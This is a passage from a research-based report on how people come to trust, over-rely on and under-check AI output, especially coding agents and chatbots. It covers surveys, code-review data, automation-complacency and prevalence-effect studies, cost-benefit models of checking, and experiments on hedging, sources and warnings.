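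People may also check one part of an agent's work carefully and approve the rest with little scrutiny. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code doesn't make this safe, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace there.

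In the same survey, people who gave their agents more freedom also approved more actions without close review. So did people who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to be enough to make people careful, although heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more approval requests. Wu and colleagues didn't recruit a representative sample, and they relied on people's own accounts of their behavior.

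### Reviewing agents' code

The clearest evidence of a change over time comes from people who review code for shared projects. Contributors propose changes through pull requests, which a reviewer can approve, comment on or send back. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. It compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second.

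Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews. When each person's reviews were divided into tenths, approvals rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. The typical size of a pull request hardly changed, so reviewers weren't just getting smaller changes.

In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of pull requests from agents and 37.8% of those from people in the same projects. By June, the approval rate for agents was about 10 points higher than for people, so the reviewers weren't just becoming more lenient about everything. Stack Overflow announced its record low in July, which means some programmers were accepting more AI-written code around the time others were reporting less trust in it.

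Yu and colleagues think that reviewers were approving out of habit, mainly because the reviewers who began to approve more often also wrote fewer comments. This is weak evidence, because better code would also give reviewers less to comment on and more reason to approve. The researchers acknowledge that the agents received updates during the study and that they had no measure of code quality. To tell habit from good judgment, they would need to know whether reviewers approved a larger share of the faulty changes over time.

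### Is the public losing trust too?

Polls of the American public do not show the fall in trust that programmers reported. Quinnipiac University asked US adults in two polls how much of the time they can trust information generated by AI.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Almost all of the time | 4% | 3% |
| Most of the time | 18% | 18% |
| Only some of the time | 51% | 49% |
| Hardly ever | 24% | 27% |

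Quinnipiac University (2026) describes the poll responses as largely unchanged from its earlier poll, Quinnipiac University (2025). Over the eleven months between the polls, the share of people who had never used AI tools fell from 33% to 27%, and the share who had used them to analyse data rose from 17% to 27%.

The first of these polls took place in 2025, so they can't show whether the public lost trust between 2024 and 2025, as programmers did. AP-NORC (2026), a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute, has a comparison that covers those years. It reports that confidence in AI-generated information has improved, and that daily use of chatbots has risen from 6% of adults in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Although 52% expect AI to do society more harm than good over the next decade, people with that view can still believe what a chatbot tells them about a tax form.

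Programmers are therefore a poor guide to whether trust has risen or fallen among everyone else. They use the tools more heavily, and for work in which mistakes often come to light, so they may be disappointed more often. The difference in levels of trust means little, because "trust the accuracy" and "trust most of the time" are different standards.

### How reliance can grow while trust falls

These surveys address only the first of the four questions about trust, which is how much people trust models on average. They can't show whether programmers over-trust AI tools, because nobody asked programmers for the probability that an answer was correct or measured how accurate their tools were. The fall from 43% to 33% could be a correction of earlier over-trust, or trust could have fallen too far while the tools improved. None of the surveys or usage records shows whether people have become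 better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence on blind trust covers how people check models' work and how often they approve it, but not how many errors they let through.

The percentage who trusted AI tools fell between 2024 and 2025, but the number of users who trusted them may have barely changed, because more people used the tools. In 2024, 62 of every 100 survey respondents used AI tools, and 43% of those users trusted them, which makes about 27 people. In 2025, 79 of every 100 used them. If 33% of those users trusted them, that is about 26 people. The number who used AI tools without saying they trusted them grew from about 35 to 53. (If the 2025 question also went to non-users, the number of trusting users could have risen.) The percentage may have fallen partly because sceptics started using the tools, rather than because existing users lost trust.

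People can use a tool without trusting it much when its mistakes are easy to find. A programmer who expects half of a model's suggestions to fail may still ask for one if testing it takes ten seconds. Nearly half of the 2026 respondents expressed a similar attitude, saying that they trust output they can easily verify. Relying on tests in this way is sensible as long as they can reveal the mistakes that matter.

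People may also distrust AI in general and still believe a particular answer. Skitka's students, for example, underestimated their flight aid but still followed many of its wrong directives. When programmers give their overall opinion in a survey, they may recall the worst mistakes they have seen. At work they see one answer at a time, and usually nothing about it looks wrong.

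## Should better models be expected to lower trust or raise it?

Better models will probably lead people to trust answers more and check them less. People should still accept fewer wrong answers per question, because a better model makes fewer errors, but the total could rise if they ask many more questions. The evidence that people check less when a system is more reliable comes mostly from studies of people who monitor machines, search images or sort job applications. Nobody seems to have tested this with language models that differ only in how often they are wrong.

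### Why blind trust might fall

People learn to trust models less after running into their mistakes. Someone new to chatbots may not know that a model can invent a function, but they learn it after spending an afternoon trying to use one that doesn't exist. By then the novelty of a machine that writes fluently has also worn off. Programmers' stated trust fell between 2024 and 2025, which fits this account.

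Confident mistakes can do lasting damage to trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had people play a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. Each player saw 60 questions, along with the system's answers and its stated confidence in each as a percentage. For each question, players judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises, so players had little to go on except the stated confidence.

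Normally, the system was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a useful guide, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. Some players then saw one or more wrong answers given with at least 70% confidence, after which the system went back to normal.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Bets won, up to question 40 | Bets won, after question 40 |
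|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

Players who had seen five confident mistakes were still betting less at the end of the game, at least 25 normal questions later. By then they could judge the answers almost as well as players who had seen none, so betting less lost them money. A single confident mistake had no clear effect.

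Distrust also spread from one type of question to the other. When the confident mistakes were all in trivia or all in maths, bets fell by 0.94 cents on that type and by 0.53 cents on the other. A programmer who catches a model inventing a package might therefore become more careful about its explanations too.

The game lasted less than seven minutes on average, and Dhuliawala and colleagues point out that longer gaps between uses might weaken the effect. A small bet is also an imperfect sign of distrust, because players were betting on their own judgment and could bet the full 10 cents if they were certain that an answer was wrong. Most importantly, the players learned the truth after every question, whereas a programmer doesn't find out about every mistake.

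Models could also reduce blind trust by stating doubt where they are likely to be wrong, so that people know which answers to check. In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But OpenAI reported that in some of its early studies of GPT-4, cautious wording seemed to encourage over-reliance because users trusted the model's careful manner. If a model often flags its doubts, people may assume that unflagged answers are safe to trust.

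The weakness of this forecast is that people have to encounter mistakes to learn from them, and a better model makes fewer. Experience should make people warier of a model that stays about as unreliable as it was, but its effect is less clear when the model keeps improving.

### Why blind trust might rise

OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the new model's risks, warned that hallucinations could become more dangerous as models became more truthful, because people build trust in a model when it gives them true information on subjects they know something about. GPT-4 itself had scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding false statements about the world.

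For a programmer, this could happen as follows:

1. The programmer tries the model on a language they know well and checks its answers.
2. Nearly all the answers are right, so checking seems like a waste of time and the programmer does less of it.
3. They start asking about things they don't know, such as the security settings of a cloud service, and trust those answers just as much.
4. The model may be wrong more often on these questions, and the programmer is less able to notice.
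5. Mistakes that the programmer doesn't notice can't lower their trust, so they carry on.

The third step is risky because success on one kind of question is a poor guide to success on another. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the idea that people judge AI too much by what humans find difficult. People find counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" much easier than writing a working program, but models that could write programs became notorious for miscounting. Similarly, a model that explains a difficult algorithm may not know the name of a simple option, even though it seems certain to.

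The last step makes a model look better than it is. Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 answers wrong and its user catches 60% of the errors, or 120. A better model gets only 50 wrong, but the user now checks less and catches 30% of them, or 15. The user sees an eightfold drop in errors when the actual drop is fourfold. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes a similar point about institutions, which get feedback only from the errors that reviewers detect.

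The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) predicts that over-reliance will grow with a model's capability and reach, as mistakes become harder to detect and people challenge the model less. It also warns that people may lose skills, which would make them worse at checking answers. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), people might stop checking facts once AI is right often enough. Most of the evidence for these predictions comes from research on other kinds of machine.

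### Automation complacency

Human-factors researchers have studied reduced checking for decades and call it automation complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines a person as complacent if they monitor an automated system less than they should and miss a failure as a result. It cites several studies in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems. In one experiment that varied reliability, people detected more failures when the system failed more often, though still fewer than people who did the task by hand. Both experts and beginners become complacent.

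Complacency also depends on how busy people are. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. A programmer with one important question may therefore check the answer properly, even if the model is usually right. Complacency is more likely when someone is fixing a bug, answering messages and approving an agent's commands at the same time.

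Some evidence points to causes other than reliability. *Understanding Is Key* describes a study of railway signallers using an automated system in their normal work. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who rarely did mainly in how well they felt they understood the system, rather than in how reliable or competent they thought it was. Signallers who understood it better and had more faith in it were happier to leave it unmonitored.

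That can be sensible if a system fails in predictable ways, because someone who understands it knows when to watch it. Such understanding helps less with language models, since a programmer may know in general how a model produces text and still not know whether it has given the right name for a particular option.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People can miss errors even when they inspect every answer, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets that people missed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images.

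Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security staff. Targets are much rarer in these jobs than in most experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1% for both cancer screening and baggage checks.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them. Across the experiments, people missed more cancerous cells when these were rare, but they also raised fewer false alarms, because they had become more inclined to answer "healthy", not because their eyesight had got worse.

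Having more people look at each image didn't help. If each person independently catches a fault with probability $d$, the chance that a majority of three catches it is

$$d^3 + 3d^2(1-d)$$

This is lower than $d$ whenever $d$ is below one half. At 10% prevalence the average student caught slightly less than half of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote among seven students did even worse. (Code review usually works differently, since one reviewer's objection can be enough to stop a change.)

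Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. To give labellers feedback, the platform mixed in images with known answers. For some labellers 20% of these feedback images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50% did. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images.

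People's experience can therefore affect how many faults they miss, even when the true fault rate stays the same. A programmer who has just seen fifty good answers in a row expects the next one to be right, which makes an error in it harder to notice.

Some of the misses may be lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after comparing 10% with 50% target prevalence in an experiment with 60 people. Reliability may not cause the mind to wander, though, because *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that people's minds wandered independently of how reliable an automated system was.

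All these studies involved looking for something, so the prevalence effect may be weaker for people who are reasoning about code. It doesn't apply to an automated test, which catches the same errors however rare they are. But someone still has to write and run the test, and they may be less likely to do so if the last fifty tests passed.

### Recruiters with a better tool

The best-known experiment on whether a more accurate tool makes people careless is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate and up to $20 more for accuracy.

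Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and told them which accuracy to expect. They practised on 12 applications with feedback and then judged 32 without it. The table covers those 32 and combines the results of recruiters working alone with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each tool's effect.

| | Followed the tool | Time per application | Right decisions |
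|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20.2 seconds | 72.3% |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30.2 seconds | 75.4% |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 18.8 seconds | 74.4% |
| Almost always right | 85% | 18.8 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters clearly worked harder with the 75% tool than with the 85% one. The effect on their decisions is less certain. The one-point difference in right decisions could easily be chance (p = 0.52). On the other measure, which also took account of how sure recruiters were of each decision, the group with the worse tool did better by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale (p = 0.05 or 0.06).

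Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no tool, although the paper's title suggests that a good tool makes people less attentive. Recruiters with the 75% tool spent 50% longer. Perhaps they saw the tool as a second opinion that they had to examine, which took longer than forming their own.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that recruiters with the 85% tool would have done better to accept all its recommendations. They overruled it about a quarter of the time and were about ten points less accurate than the tool alone. Collins also points out that one group read that its tool had been performing "very well" and the other just "well", so the wording may have influenced them more than the percentages. Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more confident about the difference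 in time.

The results also reveal a limitation of Dell'Acqua's mathematical model, in which a person who makes an effort always decides correctly. In the model, a useless tool therefore leads to perfect decisions, because it forces people to do the work. Real recruiters working alone were right only 72% of the time. When people are much less accurate than the tool, they can get better results by making less effort and accepting its recommendations.

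The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort with a tool they believe is more accurate, but not that they make worse decisions as a result. Similarly, in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people made less effort when an AI system's prediction was confident, but gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overestimated their own judgment.

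### How many wrong answers get through?

If people do check less, a better model could in principle leave them worse off. The number of wrong answers they accept is

$$\text{accepted errors} = \text{answers} \times \text{error rate} \times (1 - \text{share caught})$$

The table uses the invented figures from the earlier example and adds a case in which people ask three times as many questions.

| | Wrong | Caught | Accepted | Accepted per 1,000 answers |
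|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers, 20% wrong, 60% caught | 200 | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| 1,000 answers, 5% wrong, 30% caught | 50 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| 3,000 answers, 5% wrong, 30% caught | 150 | 45 | 105 | 35 |

With the better model, people accept 70% of the wrong answers instead of 40%, so by the usual measure they over-rely on it much more. But the answers they accept are less likely to be wrong, and they accept fewer than half as many errors for the same number of questions. They accept more errors in total only if they ask more than about 2.3 times as many questions.

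The older model led to 80 accepted errors per 1,000 answers, so reduced checking can cancel out an improvement only if the new error rate is still above 8%. A model with a 5% error rate makes 50 errors per 1,000 answers, so people would accept fewer errors than before even if they stopped checking altogether. But if the error rate had fallen from 20% to 10%, people who caught less than a fifth of the new model's errors would accept more than before.

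OpenAI's warning is therefore right that each remaining hallucination is more dangerous, because readers are less likely to notice it. But a typical answer is probably safer if the model has improved a lot, unless people also start to use it for tasks where mistakes do more harm. That could easily happen, since people who trust a model are more willing to give it important work.

Growth in use matters most to people who must deal with errors from many users, such as the maintainers of a shared code library. Naito argues that in fields where mistakes do severe harm, the number of failures matters more than the rate, and failures increase if volume grows faster than the error rate falls. The share of Stack Overflow's respondents who used AI tools grew by about 80% between 2023 and 2025, not counting any increase in the number of questions each person asked.

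### When is it worth checking?

Checking less isn't always a mistake. A check costs time, and it pays off only if the answer is wrong, the check reveals the error and the error would have done harm. If $p$ is the error rate, $s$ the share of errors that a check catches, $L$ the loss from an accepted error and $c$ the cost of the check, then checking pays when

$$p \times s \times L > c$$

Suppose a check costs 5 minutes and catches half of the errors, and an accepted error costs 100 minutes to put right. Then checking pays if

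$$p > \frac{c}{sL} = \frac{5}{0.5 \times 100} = 10\%$$

If a model has a 20% error rate, checking an answer saves 10 minutes on average and takes 5, so it is worth doing. At 5%, checking saves only 2.5 minutes, so it makes sense to skip it. But if accepting an error wastes 1,000 minutes, checking is worthwhile at any error rate above 1%, and people should check both models.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) extends this to how long to spend on a check. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to reveal an error, because any error would probably have been found already. A worker who knows the error rate stops when the remaining risk is too small to be worth another minute. In Lijo's main example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 minutes to fix, but 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. The worker then lets errors through in about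 0.85% of tasks, whether the AI is wrong 5% or 20% of the time. Until its error rate falls below 0.85%, a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of errors that get through.

Lijo's worker misses about 4% of the AI's errors when the AI is wrong 20% of the time and about 17% when it is wrong 5% of the time. The worker is making the best use of their time in both cases, so a rising share of missed errors is not necessarily a sign of complacency.

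The calculation fails if people don't know the error rate for the kind of question they are asking. Suppose 900 of a programmer's 1,000 questions are about popular tools and the model gets 2% of those wrong, while the other 100 are about obscure tools and it gets 32% of those wrong. The model makes 50 errors, or 5% overall. If checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 10%, a programmer who knows only the average will check nothing, even though the answers about obscure tools are worth checking and contain 32 of the errors.

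| | Time spent checking | Time lost to errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 minutes | 5,000 minutes | 5,000 minutes |
| Check everything | 5,000 minutes | 2,500 minutes | 7,500 minutes |
| Check only the obscure questions | 500 minutes | 3,400 minutes | 3,900 minutes |

Of these choices, checking selectively is the best and checking everything is the worst. But selective checking requires people to be good at telling reliable answers from unreliable ones, and in experiments they mostly haven't been.

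Establishing that an error rate is low also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% sure that a model is wrong less than 10% of the time, a programmer needs 29 right answers in a row on the same kind of question, assuming that every check would have revealed an error. If checks catch only half of the errors, the number rises to 59. Few people keep such records, and a new version of the model would make the old ones less useful.

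Losses vary too, and people can't always foresee them. A throwaway script may become part of a product, and a command that lists files may differ by one word from one that deletes them. Lijo calculates that people who are unsure do better to be too suspicious than too trusting. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5% of the time, a person who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task in the main example, counting the damage from extra errors. Someone who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only about 7 minutes, through unnecessary checking.

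(Lijo tested the prediction about over-trust on AI reviewers, so the results say nothing directly about people. When 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure but the reviewer's instructions gave the rate as 3%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts. With the true rate in its instructions, it caught them all.)

### Checking on someone else's behalf

So far the person who checks also suffers the loss. Many reviewers don't, and Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have shown that it becomes more expensive to keep them careful as AI improves. Suppose a company can't see how hard a reviewer works, so it pays a bonus $B$ for each answer that turns out to be right. Checking raises the chance of earning the bonus by $p \times s$, so the reviewer will check only if

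$$B > \frac{c}{p \times s}$$

If a check takes a reviewer $5 worth of effort and catches half of the errors, the bonus for catching an error has to be at least $50 to make checking worthwhile when the model is wrong 20% of the time. The minimum rises to $200 at a 5% error rate and $1,000 at 1%.

The company may find that the bonus isn't worth paying even when the check is worth doing. Suppose each accepted error costs the company $10,000. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, a check takes $5 of effort and prevents an average loss of $50. But almost every answer is right, so the company would have to pay a $1,000 bonus on almost every answer to get the reviewer to check, which would cost more than accepting the errors.

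Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, under any scheme that rewards only the accuracy of the finished work, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, summarising Bastani and Cachon's research, says that organisations may respond by delaying better AI, by relying on AI entirely and accepting its occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) showed in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that an employer might invest less in an AI system's reliability to keep a worker putting in effort.

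These results assume that reviewers respond only to money and that the company can't fine them for mistakes. Many reviewers also care about their work or reputation, so checking is unlikely to stop altogether. The argument is also weaker for a programmer who will be woken at night if the code fails. It applies best to people who approve large amounts of AI-written work that others will use.

### When each forecast holds

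Blind trust should fall where mistakes are still fairly common and soon become obvious. Installing a made-up package usually fails within seconds, unless an attacker has registered the name, so people who have made this mistake a few times have good reason to look up the next package first. People are also more likely to keep checking if it takes little effort, if they suffer the consequences of mistakes themselves, or if the model reliably flags doubtful answers.

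Better models will probably increase blind trust where mistakes are rare and stay hidden. False explanations, security holes and slightly wrong calculations can sit unnoticed in working code for months. As answers become more reliable, people have less reason to check any particular one and are less likely to spot a fault when they do. Blind trust will probably rise fastest among people who are busy, ask about unfamiliar subjects or review work for someone else.

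As models improve, the same person can come to trust them less in one respect and more in another. A programmer may learn to distrust package names and, in the same month, stop reading the explanations that come with the code. A survey question about trust in AI would average the two effects and could show no change.

More evidence supports the prediction that people will check answers less, because most current improvements make errors rarer without making the remaining ones easier to see. But the evidence from language models is thin. In the experiments that measured how often people accept wrong answers, the models were wrong about half the time or more, far more often than the best current models. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more of coding agents' work over time, but couldn't tell whether more faulty code was getting through.

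A direct test would give programmers assistants that are wrong 20%, 5% or 1% of the time, for several weeks of real work, and record which answers the programmers check and which errors they miss. The test would have to be large, because a programmer who asks 20 questions a day would see only about one wrong answer a week from the assistant with a 1% error rate. In an hour-long experiment, most people using that assistant would see none.

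## What reduces blind trust?

Blind trust falls most reliably when people can compare an answer with independent evidence, such as the passage it came from or the result of running the code. Expressing uncertainty in the answer also helps, mainly by prompting people to check. General warnings and forced pauses tend to make people accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Explanations written by a model usually make people accept more answers.

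In most experiments on these remedies, the model was wrong 30% to 50% of the time. A remedy that works under those conditions may help less for someone who sees one wrong answer a week.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt in *I'm Not Sure, But*. In 2023, 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and all of them could search the web. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but".

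People got 72.8% of the questions right when the AI system expressed doubt in the first person, compared with 63.9% when it gave the same answers without expressing doubt. Impersonal expressions of doubt raised accuracy less, to 67.9%, and that increase could be due to chance. People who had no AI system got 74.2% right, so even the best wording did no more than offset the harm from the wrong answers.

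The first-person wording lowered trust and also helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of wrong answers, while the first-person group accepted 48% of hedged wrong answers. The first-person group still accepted 89% of hedged right answers, about the same as the rate for right answers among people who saw no hedges.

This is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. If people had simply trusted the hedged answers less, they would have rejected right and wrong ones alike. Instead, the hedges seem to have led them to look elsewhere. People in this group said they searched the web themselves for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

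Kim and colleagues found no sign that hedging some answers makes people trust the rest more. The first-person group accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw a hedge. But a good model would hedge far fewer than half of its answers, and people might then treat the unhedged ones differently.

The hedges also lowered how willing people said they were to use the system, from 3.25 out of 5 without hedges to 2.91 with them. A company that competes for users therefore has a commercial reason to leave hedges out, even if its model could express doubt at the right moments.

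### Marking the doubtful part

A warning about one number is easier to act on than a warning about a whole answer. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the second of its two experiments. The first measured how much people relied on wrong answers when they had no warning.

In that first experiment, 90 people chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, looking for the most cargo space relative to length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool that ran on GPT-3.5. On the first four pairs, both groups were right more than 90% of the time, and people using the model took about half as long. The researchers had chosen the fifth pair because the model often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On that pair, 93% of people using the search engine chose correctly,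 compared with 47% of those using the model.

Of the 51 people who used the model, 27 received a wrong answer about the fifth pair. All 27 accepted it without asking again. The 11 people who split the problem into at least four smaller queries all received correct figures. Afterwards, the two groups rated their tools equally reliable.

In the second experiment, 120 people used a tool that ran on GPT-3. Some saw plain text. Others saw a measurement in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50% or less, and some of these people also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the hard pair, 26% of people with plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% who saw only red and 58% who saw both colours. The colours worked by making people ask again. Among those who had first put the whole comparison into one query, 15 of 31 people who saw colours asked a follow-up question, as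 did 2 of 19 who saw plain text. People's ratings of the tool did not fall significantly.

However, a second query could help because Spatharioti and colleagues had supplied the model with the correct measurements for everything except the first query about the hard pair. Outside an experiment, a model may repeat its mistake, and its probabilities may not separate errors from correct answers as clearly. The result shows that people will act on a precise warning, but not how often a model can give one.

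Code makes this harder, because a model can split its probability between two variable names that would work equally well. Spatharioti and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on code by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the parts a programmer would probably need to edit helped more than highlighting the parts where the model's probability was low.

### Explanations and sources

An explanation could in principle help people spot a mistake, because it gives them more to examine. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this on 308 people, who answered questions about obscure facts with help from an imaginary assistant that was right half of the time. The assistant gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both.

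| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 |
| With an explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 |

(The ratio starts below 1 because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.)

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though people were still poor at telling the two apart.

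Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When people opened one, they avoided the assistant's wrong answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't, and they spent about twice as long on the question. These differences may simply be because more careful people are more likely to open links. Even after opening a link, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

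Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the answers with self-contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers with consistent ones. With only three such questions, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions. That might help, since people still accepted most of the answers whose explanations contradicted themselves.

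Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared source text with explanations more directly. They asked 162 people to judge facts, such as where a study took place, that a model had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and a third saw an explanation written by a model. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported averages.

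| | Time per correct judgment | Judgments that were correct | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The groups judged about the same share of answers correctly, and the small differences could be due to chance. But people who read explanations accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people who had the article. Their overall accuracy was still similar because they also accepted nearly all of the right answers, and most answers were right. People who saw passages caught the most errors and saved time, but they also rejected more right answers.

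The explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. The researchers told the explaining model to justify every answer, even the wrong ones, though it sometimes objected anyway. They told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", so participants believed they were reading a second opinion when they were usually reading a justification. An honest checker would do less harm, but a chat assistant's ordinary explanation is also a justification of its own answer.

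The planted errors, such as Alberta in place of Scotland, were also easy to expose. When an answer combined information from several parts of an article, people judged it most accurately with the full text, though the difference between the full text and the passages could be due to chance. For a programmer, the equivalent of a passage would be the list of a function's options, copied from the official documentation and placed beside the code. The answering model shouldn't paraphrase the list, because a paraphrase could repeat the mistake in the code.

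### Warnings and forced pauses

Bo and colleagues compared three ways to slow people down before they accept a model's advice. All 400 participants first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was equally likely to be good or bad. Some people saw it unchanged, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, with the uncertain words highlighted, or as an argument that never stated the answer. The table gives the results for logic questions from a law-school entrance exam, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

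| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three versions reduced over-reliance here, but only the reminder improved the ratio by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.04). The reminder did not have this effect in a second task, where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. Because the researchers ran many comparisons, one result just below the usual threshold is weak evidence. On the bean task, leaving the answer unstated cut the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85% to 57%, but also cut the share who moved towards good advice from 91% to 67%.

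People rated all three of these versions as less helpful than ordinary advice. In the bean task, leaving the answer unstated also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to the time they spent on the question itself. A reminder adds almost no burden, but each participant saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a sentence that appears under every answer.

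Deciding before seeing the model's answer is another kind of forced pause, and it should make people notice when they disagree with the model. But the people who saw ordinary advice had also decided first, and they still switched to more than half of the wrong suggestions on the logic questions. No group skipped this step, so the experiment can't show how much it helped. A programmer would also have to write a solution before reading the model's, and so would lose most of the time the model was supposed to save.

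### Paying people to think for themselves

People may accept an answer they doubt because working it out isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule. Let $P_{AI}$ and $P_H$ be the chances that the AI and the person are right, $\lambda$ the cost of the person's effort, $\gamma$ the reward for a right answer and $\beta$ the penalty for a wrong one. A person who cares only about the payoff accepts the AI's answer when

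$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

Suppose a person earns 6p for a right answer, loses nothing for a wrong one, and finds working out the answer themselves as unpleasant as losing 1p. They will then defer to the AI unless they are at least 17 percentage points more accurate than it is, even if they know exactly how accurate both are.

The researchers tried to correct this with a bonus for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to label up to 30 distorted pictures with help from an image-recognition system, which is not a language model. For each picture, people could accept the system's label or choose their own. One group earned 6p for each right label. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they chose it themselves. A third earned 3p, plus 6p if they chose it themselves on a picture where the system was unsure.

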